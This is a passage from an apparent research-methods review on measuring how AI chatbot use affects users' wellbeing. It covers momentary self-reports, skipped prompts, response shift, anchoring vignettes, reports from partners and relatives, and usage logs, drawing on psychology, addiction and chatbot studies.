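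Those 36 were also the patients who coped best. About half of the people clinicians approached declined to take part. The researchers excluded another eight who answered fewer than a third of the prompts. Six of the eight were acutely psychotic, and people with worse delusions and hallucinations were more likely to answer too few prompts.

People with schizophrenia report more accurately on a simple fact, such as whether they are at home. *GPS mobility as a digital biomarker of negative symptoms in schizophrenia* (Depp, Bashem and colleagues, 2019) compared answers to prompts about being at home with location data from 86 outpatients and 56 healthy people. The correlation was 0.64 for the outpatients and 0.54 for the healthy group. But outpatients reported being at home at 62% of prompts, while GPS data showed them there 74% of the time. For healthy people the figures were 46% and 51%. Some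 outpatients may have under-reported their time at home, or the GPS may have recorded hours when no prompts arrived.

The evidence NeuRA summarised on clinical self-monitoring was already fairly good for depression, and depressed people answer about as many prompts as healthy people do. *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention* found that 16 of the 25 depression studies that reported response rates had rates above 85%. However, some patients dropped out because their symptoms had got worse, and a safety study most needs to keep those patients.

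Drug studies can check self-reports against chemical tests. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Illicit Drug Use*, Linas, Genz and colleagues (2016) asked 109 people in Baltimore to report each use of heroin or cocaine on a handheld device for a month. The participants also wore patches that detected the drugs in their sweat. Their reports matched the patch results in 70% of weeks for cocaine and 72% for heroin.

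Patches detected cocaine in 212 weeks, and in 79 of those the participant had reported none. For heroin, the opposite mismatch was more common, with participants reporting use in 70 weeks when the patch was negative. People seldom invent heroin use, so the patches may have missed some.

Participants in the same study also answered a weekly computer questionnaire, which agreed with the patches better than the device did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the questionnaire scored 0.72 for cocaine and the device scored 0.51. Reports made in the moment aren't necessarily more accurate if people have to remember to start them while using drugs. In *Feasibility of a Mobile Phone App to Support Recovery From Addiction*, a Chinese pilot study, participants received a survey on their phones every day, but they answered only 49% of the surveys, and their answers agreed with urine tests barely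 more than expected by chance.

### How asking changes the answers

People often give more extreme answers at the start of a study than later. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* (Blozis, 2024) describes this pattern in diary studies, where it is sometimes called initial elevation. If participants' first reports of sadness are too high, they will seem to become less sad over the following days whatever they do. Researchers who gave everyone a chatbot on day one could easily mistake this apparent improvement for an effect of the chatbot.

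The effect doesn't always appear. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) cite several studies that found it and one analysis that found little sign of it. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no sign of it. The effect is easy to guard against. Researchers can add a day or two of practice prompts and discard the answers, and a comparison group that starts at the same time should show the same initial pattern.

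Reactivity is a change caused by being asked questions, and sometimes it is a real change in the person's state. In *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Smartphone-Based Real-Time Assessment of Suicide*, one participant said that when he already felt bad, the prompts "exacerbated things a bit". A chatbot user who has to report every late-night session may also start going to bed earlier, which is good for the user but means the study no longer measures ordinary use.

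In other cases only the reporting changes. In an experiment by Stone and colleagues (2026), people who repeatedly answered the same anxiety questions came to apply a higher standard for what counted as anxiety. Their scores would fall even if they were just as anxious as before. An experience sampling study can therefore cause a small response shift itself.

Participants also get bored, and the quality of their answers can decline even when the response rate is high. In one week-long study that Stone and colleagues cite, implausibly fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* found that people kept answering at the same rate over time but that their answers became more uniform and more careless.

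People get faster with practice, so speed alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stone and colleagues also cite a comparison of self-reports with objective measurements that found faster answers but little change in quality. It makes sense to record how long each answer takes, include an occasional attention check and see whether the results hold without the fastest responders. Carelessness is most dangerous when it differs between groups, for instance if people made to give up their chatbot resent the study and rush through it.

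### The prompts people don't answer

Suppose a user has ten good days with a mood of 70 out of 100 and four bad days with a mood of 30. The true average is

(10 × 70 + 4 × 30) / 14 = 58.6

Now suppose that she answers 90% of prompts on good days and 40% on bad days. That is equivalent to nine good days and 1.6 bad ones, so the recorded average is

(9 × 70 + 1.6 × 30) / 10.6 = 64.0

Her mood looks more than five points better than it was, even though she answered 76% of the prompts, a normal rate that few researchers would worry about.

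A comparison group doesn't fully remove the bias from skipped prompts. If heavy chatbot use turns two of the good days into bad ones, the true average falls to 52.9, a loss of 5.7 points. But if heavy users skip prompts by the same rule as the comparison group, their recorded average is 60.0, a loss of only 4.0 points. The comparison therefore understates the harm by almost a third.

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. *When Missing Data Speak* gives the example of a patient who stops logging his mood because it has got worse.

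Researchers have a hard time finding out how often bad moods lead people to skip prompts, because they don't know how someone felt when a prompt went unanswered. Most studies use the person's previous answer instead. *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning* cites a study of 261 people in which bad mood and stress made them less likely to answer the next prompt. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, a study of psychotherapy patients, found that earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict a missed prompt. Neither result settles the question, because someone can feel fine at noon and terrible at three. A participant in the suicide study quoted above said that when he was in a bad mood, he swiped the notification away.

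Phones can record where people are when they miss a survey prompt. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) sent 26,750 prompts to 592 German adults while an app collected data on location, noise and phone use. People answered 78% of the prompts and were more likely to answer at home. By far the best predictor was how reliably they had answered before. Given one answered and one missed prompt, the researchers' model correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, but only 59% of the time without that history. Misses were therefore not purely random, though people's surroundings explained little. The prompts also arrived only when someone was using the phone, so we can learn little from the study about people who had put it away.

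Researchers can ask participants each evening why they missed a prompt, with a one-tap answer such as "busy", "asleep" or "didn't feel up to it". They can also test how much their result depends on the missing answers, as Goldberg, Bolt and Davidson (2021), in *Data Missing Not at Random in Mobile Health Research*, recommend. In the example with ten good days, the estimate changes like this:

| Assumed mood at missed prompts | Estimated average |
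|---|---|
| Same as at answered prompts | 64.0 |
| 10 points lower | 61.5 |
| 20 points lower | 59.1 |
| 30 points lower | 56.7 |

The data can't show which row is right. If the chatbot looks harmless in every plausible row, the missing answers have little effect on the conclusion, but if it looks harmless only in the top row, the study provides little evidence that it is harmless.

### Before and after a chatbot session

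Ventura and Köbis (2024), in *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships*, propose combining experience sampling with records of how people use AI companions. One way is to ask users about their mood when they open a chatbot and again when they close it. The two ratings are within an hour or so of each other, which leaves little time for memory to fade or standards to change. The difference between them measures how the user's mood changed around that session.

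People often turn to a chatbot when they feel bad, and bad moods tend to lift anyway, so a rise in mood during a session doesn't show how much the chatbot helped. Suppose a user's mood rises from 40 to 55 during a session. If it also rises from 40 to 50 over the same period when she feels equally bad and doesn't open the chatbot, only 5 of the 15 points could be due to the chatbot. Researchers can collect these comparison moments by prompting users to rate their mood at random times through the day. In a stronger design, they would ask users to wait half an hour before starting a session on a random half of occasions, with an exception for anyone in distress.

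Even a real improvement during sessions doesn't show that the user is better off in the long run. Consider these invented figures:

| | Mood before a session | Mood after a session | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Fourth month | 40 | 50 | +10 |

Every session helps by the same amount, but by the fourth month the user feels only as good after a session as she once did before one. A cigarette can likewise relieve a craving that smoking created. The harm may also occur outside the session, as when a pleasant conversation at one in the morning leads to a miserable day at work.

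Some evidence suggests that short-term and long-term effects can differ in this way. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt slightly better just after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but their wellbeing at the end was no different. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. A study of sessions therefore also needs prompts at random times, a question the next morning, and bursts of prompts months apart. The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues used daily reports, which aren't tied to sessions.

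### Re-rating the past: the then-test

Someone who rates their wellbeing at 60 in both January and June may mean different things by the two ratings. Even a perfect schedule of prompts can't reveal this change, called a response shift, but three methods are designed to detect it. Researchers should use all three with both chatbot users and the comparison group so that they can compare the shift in each.

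In a then-test, people rate themselves at the start and again at the end. At the end they also re-rate how they were at the start, using their present standards. Suppose that a user rates her social life 6 out of 10 in January and 6 again in June, but says in June that her life in January now looks like an 8:

- Change in the ordinary scores: 6 − 6 = 0
- Change in her standard: 8 − 6 = +2
- Change by June's standard: 6 − 8 = −2

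She has become easier to please, which hid a decline in her social life.

The then-test assumes that people remember their earlier state and judge both periods by the same standard. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* explains that researchers ask the two questions close together for this reason. The main objection, stated in its title, is that the then-test removes an error caused by changed standards but may add one caused by bad memory. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, concluded that recall bias probably affects retrospective ratings.

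People may also infer what they used to be like from how much they think they have changed. A user who believes that a chatbot improved her life may conclude that she was very unhappy before she used it. *Assessment of two different types of bias* found a small bias of this kind among medical students. In retrospect, they rated their earlier abilities less than 0.2 standard deviations lower than they had at the time, and slightly lower still when they could see their past and present ratings together. Differences of that size mattered little for the students but would matter a lot in chatbot research, where the effects are often smaller.

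The extra questions can distort the results. Stone and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a randomised study by Nolte and colleagues in which including then-test questions changed people's answers about the present. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking about the present first, on a page that participants can't go back to, or by giving the then-test to only a random half of each group.

### Rating other people: anchoring vignettes

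An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person, whom participants rate on the same scale they use for themselves. For example, participants might read, "Anna works from home. She eats lunch alone, phones her sister on Sundays and sees a friend about once a month. How lonely is Anna, from 0 to 10?" The description is the same every time, so if participants' ratings of Anna change, their standard may have changed.

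Say a user rates both himself and Anna 6 in January. In June he rates both of them 4. His own score suggests he has become less lonely, but he still rates himself as lonely as Anna, so the whole improvement could come from a change in what he counts as lonely. If he had given himself a 4 and Anna a 6, the improvement would be more believable. Researchers use several vignettes, from mild to severe, because a person's standard may change at only one end of the scale.

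This requires people to judge themselves and Anna by the same standard, and to picture Anna's situation the same way each time. A heavy user might start to assume that Anna also has a chatbot to talk to. He might also remember that he gave her a 6 and repeat it. Researchers can make this less likely by changing the name and details while keeping the severity the same.

The more serious objection is that people can judge others accurately and still misjudge themselves. A user may recognize that Anna is isolated and rate her exactly as he did in January, yet not notice that he now sees fewer people than she does. Vignettes can detect a changed standard but not this lack of insight. A partial remedy is to ask factual questions as well, such as how often the user saw a friend last month, and compare his answers with Anna's description.

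### Testing whether the questions still mean the same

Longitudinal measurement invariance needs no extra questions, only a questionnaire with several items that people answer at least twice. The researcher assumes that one underlying state, such as loneliness, drives the answers to all the items:

answer = starting level of the item + weight of the item × underlying state + noise

The starting level, or intercept, is the answer people give at a fixed level of the underlying state. The weight, or loading, is how strongly the answer responds when that state changes. The test then goes in steps:

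1. Check that the same items belong together at each time.
2. Require each item to have the same weight at each time, and see whether the model fits the data clearly worse.
3. Require each item to have the same starting level as well, and check the fit again.
4. If the fit gets worse, find the items responsible and let them vary.

Researchers usually interpret a change in an item's starting level as recalibration, a change in its weight as reprioritisation and a change in how items group together as reconceptualisation. If chatbot users' answers to "How often do you feel you lack companionship?" fall over six months while their answers about feeling left out and isolated stay the same, the companionship item now has a lower starting level, perhaps because users have begun to count the chatbot as a companion.

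*Measurement bias detection with Kronecker product restricted models for multivariate longitudinal data* applied such a model to patients' quality of life on 13 occasions. At the same overall level of health problems, patients reported less and less pain over the first four weeks after treatment, and then the reports levelled off. The test can show that answers to one item changed relative to the rest, but not why. Patients may have become used to the pain and rated it more mildly, or their pain may have eased faster than their other problems, in which case their answers were accurate.

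Researchers rarely run this test on experience sampling data. *When our measurements are different every day* searched for papers published since 1950 on such data and found only 14 with "measurement" in the title and 9 with "bias". Many studies can't run the test because they save time by asking only one question about each state. A chatbot study should therefore include at least three or four items on each state it will compare over months.

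The method also assumes that at least some items have kept their meaning, because it compares the others with them. If users become easier to please about everything, every answer rises and the model records an improvement in wellbeing. Vignettes have a better chance of catching this shift, because Anna's ratings would change too.

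## Reports from people who know the user

All the methods in the previous section rely on users' own answers. A man who hasn't noticed that he is neglecting his children can answer every prompt and rate every vignette sincerely without revealing it. His wife may have noticed months ago and could serve as a collateral informant. Her answers would depend on her own standards rather than his.

### What other people can see

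In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire predicts that who judges a trait best depends on how visible and desirable the trait is. People should know their own hidden traits best, such as how anxious they are. Others should be better judges of traits that people badly want to have, such as intelligence, because it is hard to be neutral about oneself.

Vazire tested whether people or their friends judge a person's traits more accurately. She had 165 people rate themselves and four friends rate each of them, then compared both sets of ratings with an independent measure of how the participants behaved in a laboratory. To measure anxiety, she had participants give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders looked for nervous hand and mouth movements on the video. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*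 (2010), her essay for the National Humanities Center, reports that people's own ratings were more accurate for anxiety and self-esteem, while their friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity. Accuracy did not differ for assertiveness and talkativeness.

In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl had participants wear a recorder that switched on at intervals for four days. They then compared the recorded behaviour with participants' ratings of themselves and with ratings by people close to them. The two kinds of rating were about equally accurate overall, but participants were better at judging how much they argued, and the people close to them were better at judging how often they attended class. An informant's report can therefore add to a person's own report, but it can't serve as the standard for checking it.

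For chatbot users, this suggests asking the user about loneliness and asking both the user and their partner about bedtimes. The partner may be the better judge of whether someone is a patient father, since most fathers want to be patient and may overrate themselves. But Vazire studied stable traits, and a chatbot study needs users and partners to notice changes over months, which is a different skill.

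*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* pooled 152 samples with 33,033 people and found that average self-ratings and informant ratings of personality differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. In Vazire's research, however, friends and relatives described participants more favourably than participants described themselves. If partners rate heavy chatbot users well below the users' own ratings, and partners of non-users show no such gap, the users may have lost insight or their partners may resent the chatbot.

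### How closely people and their informants agree

Few researchers have checked adults' accounts against anyone else's. Achenbach and colleagues (2005) searched 51,000 articles and found usable correlations in 108, according to *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology*, a summary by ASEBA, which publishes psychiatric questionnaires. There is far more evidence on children and adolescents. De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues (2015) pooled 341 studies in *The validity of the multi-informant approach*. For adults, *Collateral reports and cross-informant agreement about adult psychopathology in 14 societies* covers 8,302 pairs. Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) compared 20,886 Estonian adults with informants, usually their partners, in *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*.

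| People rated | Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (2005 review) | Substance use | 0.68 |
| Adults (2005 review) | Outward problems, such as aggression | 0.44 |
| Adults (2005 review) | Inward problems, such as anxiety | 0.43 |
| Adults (2005 review) | Any problem, using different questionnaires | 0.30 |
| Adults in 14 societies | Emotional and behavioural problems | 0.47 |
| Estonian adults | Life satisfaction | 0.48 |
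| Children and adolescents | Outward problems | 0.30 |
| Children and adolescents | Inward problems | 0.25 |

In the studies behind the first three rows, both people answered questionnaires with similar content. Agreement was lower when the questionnaires differed, so in a chatbot study both people should answer questions about the same things where possible.

The figure for life satisfaction is surprisingly high, given that nobody else can observe it. One reason may be that people talk about how satisfied they are. If a user tells his partner every evening that he has never been happier, her rating will partly repeat his, so the two ratings are less independent than they look.

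A correlation of 0.48 may mean that somebody is wrong, but a similar figure can arise when both people report accurately. If two people judge the same thing with independent errors, and each rating correlates 0.69 with the truth, their ratings will correlate 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48. Suppose instead that a user's life has four parts (home, work, friends and time alone) that vary independently and by equal amounts. If the user reports accurately on the total, and his partner reports accurately on home, the only part she sees, their ratings will correlate 1/√4 = 0.50.

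The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases, but choosing informants carefully can help. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* combines reports from adolescents, their parents and observers outside the home. A problem that all three report is probably general, while one that appears only in reports from the home may occur only there. For an adult chatbot user, the informants could be a partner and a colleague. If the user and partner both describe irritable evenings and the colleague has seen no irritability, the colleague's report may still be accurate.

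### Symptoms at a memory clinic

People may rate some of their symptoms higher than an informant does and others lower. Krejčí, Matušková and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults*, gave the same 34-item checklist to 127 patients at a Czech memory clinic and to someone close to each of them, usually a spouse. None of the patients had dementia, but 89 had mild cognitive impairment. The study also included 26 healthy volunteers with informants. For the five kinds of symptom and the total score, correlations between self-ratings and informant ratings ranged from 0.23 (socially inappropriate behaviour) to 0.55 (the total).

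Healthy volunteers reported more mood symptoms than their informants did, averaging 0.58 against 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 18. Among patients with cognitive impairment, informants reported more problems with impulse control, such as irritability and aggression, than the patients did, averaging 2.52 against 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 36. This fits Vazire's model, since low mood is easy to hide and few people like to think of themselves as aggressive. But the differences are small in absolute terms, and the mood result was one of several comparisons and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

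Informants' ratings also tracked the patients' cognitive test results better than the patients' own ratings did. After adjustment for age, sex and education, five links between informants' ratings and test results were significant, against one for patients' own ratings. The gap between the two ratings, which some researchers use to measure insight, predicted test results less well than the informant's rating alone. Krejčí and colleagues suggest that informants may give a more accurate picture of a patient's current cognitive state. The tests didn't measure mood, so these results don't show that informants are right about it. A wife who sees her husband forgetting appointments, for example, may start to see him as withdrawn too.

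### Partners and relatives in alcohol research

Alcohol researchers have used informants for decades. *Drinking reports from collateral individuals* (2003), a review, concluded that people with alcohol problems generally report their drinking accurately. When their accounts differed from an informant's, the drinkers nearly always described themselves as worse off. Informants mostly erred by missing things, so an informant's report of no problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

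Drinkers and informants agreed most when the informant was a partner, saw the drinker often and felt confident. Sobell, Agrawal and Sobell (1997), in *Factors Affecting Agreement between Alcohol Abusers' and Their Collaterals' Reports*, found much the same in 120 pairs. They also noticed that some informants gave very specific answers while admitting they weren't sure of them, perhaps because an interviewer had asked for a number. They advise researchers running treatment studies to accept only confident reports.

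Discarding reports from the least confident informants, however, could remove the most withdrawn people from the analysis, because those informants are likely to be the ones who rarely see the participant. Confident informants can also be wrong. Sobell and colleagues measured agreement, and a wife can agree confidently with her husband because he is her only source. A blood test like the one in the Ugandan trial is a much stronger check on concealment.

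*Overcoming Addictions, a Web-Based Application, and SMART Recovery* describes a trial in which problem drinkers used online or group support. At the start, at three months and at six months, 97 partners, relatives or others close to them also reported on their drinking. Correlations between the drinkers' own reports and those of people close to them ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 at the first two points. By six months they had fallen to 0.46 for the share of days without alcohol and 0.31 for the number of drinks on drinking days.

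Informants and drinkers also disagreed about whether the drinkers were still improving. Between three and six months, informants reported that the share of days without alcohol rose from 76.4% to 84.6%, while the drinkers reported almost no change, from 70.3% to 70.1%. The drinkers may have become better at hiding their drinking, or the informants may have seen what they hoped to see.

The trial's main comparison was more robust. Neither source showed a detectable difference between the groups in how drinking changed over time. If informants in every group are equally hopeful, that constant bias cancels out when the groups are compared.

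### Parents of young chatbot users

Studies of chatbot users seldom collect reports from both the user and someone who knows them. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, describe direct comparisons of parents and adolescents as rare. The survey of 185 harm reports and the hospital cases described earlier include accounts from relatives, but neither was designed to measure how well those accounts match the users' own.

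Berkane and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, 1,489 from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents. Parents raised sexual or otherwise unsuitable content in 47% of their posts, compared with 6% of teenagers' posts. Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts, compared with 5% of parents' posts. The two groups mentioned attachment and dependence about equally often, in 19% of teenagers' posts and 16% of parents'.

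Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents notice problems that leave visible signs. A parent can catch a child awake at two in the morning or spot sexual messages in a chat log, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. Loneliness was prominent in teenagers' posts but largely absent from parents' descriptions.

These posts don't measure how much a parent misses about their own teenager, because the parents and teenagers came from different families. Parents may also post because they have found something alarming. The benefits they mentioned were often for much younger children.

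Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. The adolescents read two short conversations, one with a warm chatbot and one with a chatbot that kept reminding the user it was an AI, and said which they preferred. Those who preferred the warm chatbot rated themselves 6.4 points more anxious than those who preferred the other, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Their parents rated their family relationships 5.3 points lower than the other parents did. A tendency among the adolescents to answer gloomily can't explain both results, because the parents supplied one of them.

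But Kim and colleagues asked parents and adolescents about different things, so their study doesn't measure how well their reports agree. Parents' ratings of depression did not differ significantly between the groups, but we can't tell whether the adolescents were equally depressed or the parents missed a difference. They could plausibly have missed one, since *Cross-informant ratings on emotional and behavioral problems in Nepali adolescents* found that parents and teachers reported fewer problems than adolescents themselves did, in line with studies from other countries.

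### Choosing and questioning informants

A chatbot study can borrow most of its procedure from addiction research. CASAA's *Confidential Information Form* (1996), from an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, asks participants to name three people who know them fairly well, see them regularly and could talk to researchers "without creating problems for you". Adapted to chatbots, the steps could be:

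1. Before assigning anyone to a group, ask each participant for three names, including the person they spend the most time with.
2. Get the participant's signed permission to contact these people, and let the participant change the names or withdraw permission at any time.
3. Contact each informant, explain the study and ask for their own consent.
4. Use two informants from different settings, such as a partner and a colleague, and keep the third in reserve.
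5. Question them separately from the participant, in the same week, and go back to the same people at each later stage.
6. Each time, ask first how many days and hours they spent with the participant that week. Let them answer "I didn't see", and ask how sure they are of the rest.

Participants who choose their own informants may pick someone flattering, so researchers should ask for the person they spend the most time with. Researchers shouldn't contact a more critical witness without the participant's permission. Treuer and Incze describe a woman who came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's messages, and a call from researchers to him could have made things worse. If a participant withdraws permission, the researcher should record when, because a sudden loss of trust in a partner may be a warning sign.

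On the CASAA form, researchers promise not to pass participants' answers to informants. Researchers should also promise not to pass informants' answers to participants, because a wife is unlikely to write that her husband ignores the children if he might read it. Each person needs a private link, and both should know in advance what the researchers would do if an answer suggested that someone was in danger. Kim and colleagues had parents pass the survey link on to their children, which is convenient but makes it easy for a parent to watch the child answer.

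Informants should mostly answer questions about what they saw. *Acute alcohol-related dysfunction as a predictor of employment status*, a study of working-age Russian men, divided its questions in this way. The researchers took drinking bouts and visible dysfunction from another member of the household, and the volume of alcohol from the man himself. For chatbot users the division might look like this:

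| Subject | Question about the user's experience | Question about the past seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | How rested did you feel? | On how many nights was the person still awake after 1 a.m.? |
| Company | How lonely did you feel? | On how many days did the person eat a meal with someone else? |
| Mood | How happy did you feel? | On how many days did the person lose their temper or cry? |
| Work or study | How satisfied are you with your work? | How many days did the person miss? |

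The user should answer both columns and the informant only the last one. Researchers can then compare their answers to the same questions without asking the informant to guess how the user feels. Counting days also helps prevent one dramatic incident from distorting the whole report. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which parents judged risk from single events, such as a mention of suicide, while experts looked for patterns over time.

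### Problems that chatbot use creates

People mostly use chatbots alone and on their own phones, so informants can't reliably estimate the hours of use. Usage logs can supply that figure. Informants can still report behavior that accompanies chatbot use, such as staying up late and missing meals. Researchers shouldn't ask them to read the conversations, because that would invade the user's privacy and probably change what the user writes.

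Some of the users at greatest risk may have nobody to nominate as an informant. Informants are hard to get even in a general population. Of 73,266 Estonian speakers who completed the survey by Mõttus and colleagues, only 20,886 (29%) ended up in the analysis, mostly because the others invited nobody or their informant didn't respond. The people left out were 0.14 standard deviations less satisfied with their lives than those included. If chatbots mainly harm people who live alone, a study that requires an informant could miss most of the harm. Researchers should admit people without informants, report their results separately and record how many participants could name nobody.

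Researchers can also use informants who aren't close to the user. In *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*, Lowman, Patrick and colleagues (2021) had prison case managers rate 322 Italian prisoners against short descriptions of three personality traits. The case managers' ratings helped predict other measures, adding to what the prisoners' own answers could predict. A tutor or support worker might do the same for an isolated chatbot user, though they would see only a small part of the user's life.

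Informants may also see less of a user as the user spends more time with an AI. Suppose a woman spends five evenings a week with her brother in January and sees him in low spirits on two of them. By June he spends most evenings with a chatbot. She sees him twice a week, and he is low on one of those evenings. The share of their evenings on which he is low has risen from 40% to 50%, but the number has fallen from two to one, so the number alone would suggest that he had improved. If researchers also record how often she sees him, they can calculate the share and see that the two now meet less. They still can't tell what his other five evenings are like, and he may visit her only when he feels well enough.

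Finally, some relatives dislike AI. If half the informants in a trial do, and they rate a user 0.3 standard deviations lower whenever they believe the user has a chatbot, this bias alone will make the chatbot group look 0.15 standard deviations worse off. An informant's bias can also create false links between their answers. Lowman and colleagues cite a study of violent couples in which women's ratings of their partners' psychopathic traits predicted the violence the women reported, but not the violence the men admitted. Similarly, when a wife reports both her husband's chatbot use and his mood, her opinion of him may influence both answers.

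The best protection against informants' prejudice about AI is to keep them unaware of which group the user is in. This is feasible when a trial compares two versions of a chatbot, but much harder in a deactivation experiment, because a partner will probably notice that the user has stopped. Researchers can still describe the study to informants as one about technology and daily life, and leave any questions about AI until the end. They should also ask informants what they think of AI before the trial, so that they can adjust for it later, and ask them afterwards to guess the user's group. If only informants who dislike AI and guessed correctly report harm, their reports may well reflect prejudice.

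Informants can also get used to a problem. A husband who found his wife's late nights alarming in January may consider them normal by June and report that her sleep is fine. This is a response shift in the informant, and another reason to ask him how many nights she was awake after 1 a.m.

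## Usage records, conversation text and behavioural tests

The company that runs a chatbot stores the time of every message, whereas partners and parents can't reliably estimate how much someone uses it. Researchers can also analyse what people write to a chatbot, or give them a choice or a task and see what they do. These methods all provide behavioural markers, which are things a person does that researchers take as signs of their state, and none requires users to judge themselves accurately. But many markers show only how people use a chatbot, so researchers need separate evidence of whether that use is good or bad for them.

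### What usage logs record and miss

A usage log is the provider's or device's record of when and how much a person used a chatbot. Researchers can use it to count someone's messages and active days, and to see how late at night they wrote.

A provider's log covers only its own product, so a user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude seems to have quit. A family that shares an account looks like one heavy user. A phone's screen-time record covers every app on the phone but nothing on a laptop. Hours of use are also hard to define, because someone may leave a chat window open while cooking dinner, and a coding agent, which carries out long programming tasks by itself, can keep working after its user goes to bed. Counting the messages a person sent avoids both errors. Researchers should also ask participants which chatbots they use and who else uses their accounts.

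Even an incomplete log is usually a better measure of use than memory. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (2021), Parry, Davidson and colleagues pooled 106 comparisons from before ChatGPT. People's own reports of how much they used digital media correlated only 0.38 with the logs. Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even less, at 0.25, but this doesn't necessarily mean people answered wrongly, since someone can spend hours on a phone for work without feeling hooked.

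Errors this large can hide a real association. Suppose the true correlation between chatbot use and wellbeing is −0.20. If self-reported use correlates 0.38 with actual use and the errors are random, the correlation in a survey will be only 0.38 × −0.20 = −0.08. But the errors may not be random. If lonely people remember their chatbot sessions better than others do, reported use will correlate with loneliness even when logged use does not.

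Chatbot users' stated reasons for using a chatbot can also differ from how they use it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their chatbot in their own words. Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

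These figures don't show that people were hiding anything. The first question allowed only one answer, and someone can use a chatbot mainly for fun and still think of it as a friend. Labelling errors could also account for much of the 92.9%. Participants shared about 20 sessions each, so if the model wrongly labelled one ordinary session in ten, 88% of people would have at least one false label (1 − 0.9²⁰).

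### Matching wellbeing answers to logs

Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude users measured use from logs and surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the study, lists four measures of wellbeing: life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. On Claude.ai, time spent, active days, number of conversations and time as a customer had almost no correlation with any of them. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not score clearly lower either, though 1% of this sample is only about 22 people.

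Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reports a survey in which 86% of people described their use of AI as a deliberate choice and 76% said they felt in control of how much they used it, but 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit. People who scored higher for deliberate use also scored higher on measures of wellbeing: self-knowledge (a correlation of 0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17).

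The comparison between deliberate use and amount of use favours deliberate use, because people rated it in the same survey as their wellbeing, while the amount of use came from logs. The comparison therefore does not by itself show that how people use AI matters more than how much they use it. Someone who tends to give generous ratings will score high on both questionnaires, but this habit does not affect their logged use. If the habit accounted for 15% of the variation in each score, it would produce a correlation of 0.15 by itself, almost as large as the one between deliberate use and life satisfaction. When Anthropic adjusted for this kind of habit, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, while the other two shrank.

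The questions also overlap. A person who says she controls her AI use will probably also say she relies on her own judgement, which was part of the self-knowledge measure. Logs could provide a more independent test of control. Researchers could ask users every Sunday which hours they intend to keep free of chatbots, then count the messages they send in those hours. They could also check how many of the 69% who said they could easily go a day without AI ever do so.

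The finding that the amount of use hardly matters has a related weakness: although the logs measured use objectively, people still rated their own wellbeing. A response shift among heavy users could therefore have hidden a harm, and the study had no comparison group of non-users to check for one. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, adds that Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, which makes the answers harder to compare with those from other studies.

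Capability was the only one of the four scores that changed significantly. Among the people who answered twice, it fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27, three times as much. People may have lost skills, though the study did not test them. The item that fell most was about gaining new knowledge and skills, so people may instead have been learning more slowly. September is also when many young people start a course or a job, which can make anyone feel less competent. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall.

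The interviews are another reason to doubt that the capability score measures skill. Of 535 people who discussed their skills, 15% described one that had got worse, but this group did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may now count what AI can do as part of what they can do. That would be a type of response shift called reconceptualisation, because "I can build an app" would no longer mean that the person can build one alone. The score could then stay the same even if people had lost skills.

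Self-knowledge is even harder to measure by asking people about it. In March, 83% of respondents agreed that they clearly knew what they thought and believed about important matters, but someone whose opinions a chatbot had gradually changed could agree just as sincerely.

### How classifiers label conversations

Logs show when people write but not what they write about. To study the content of millions of conversations, researchers use classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Most are now language models that answer a written question about each conversation.

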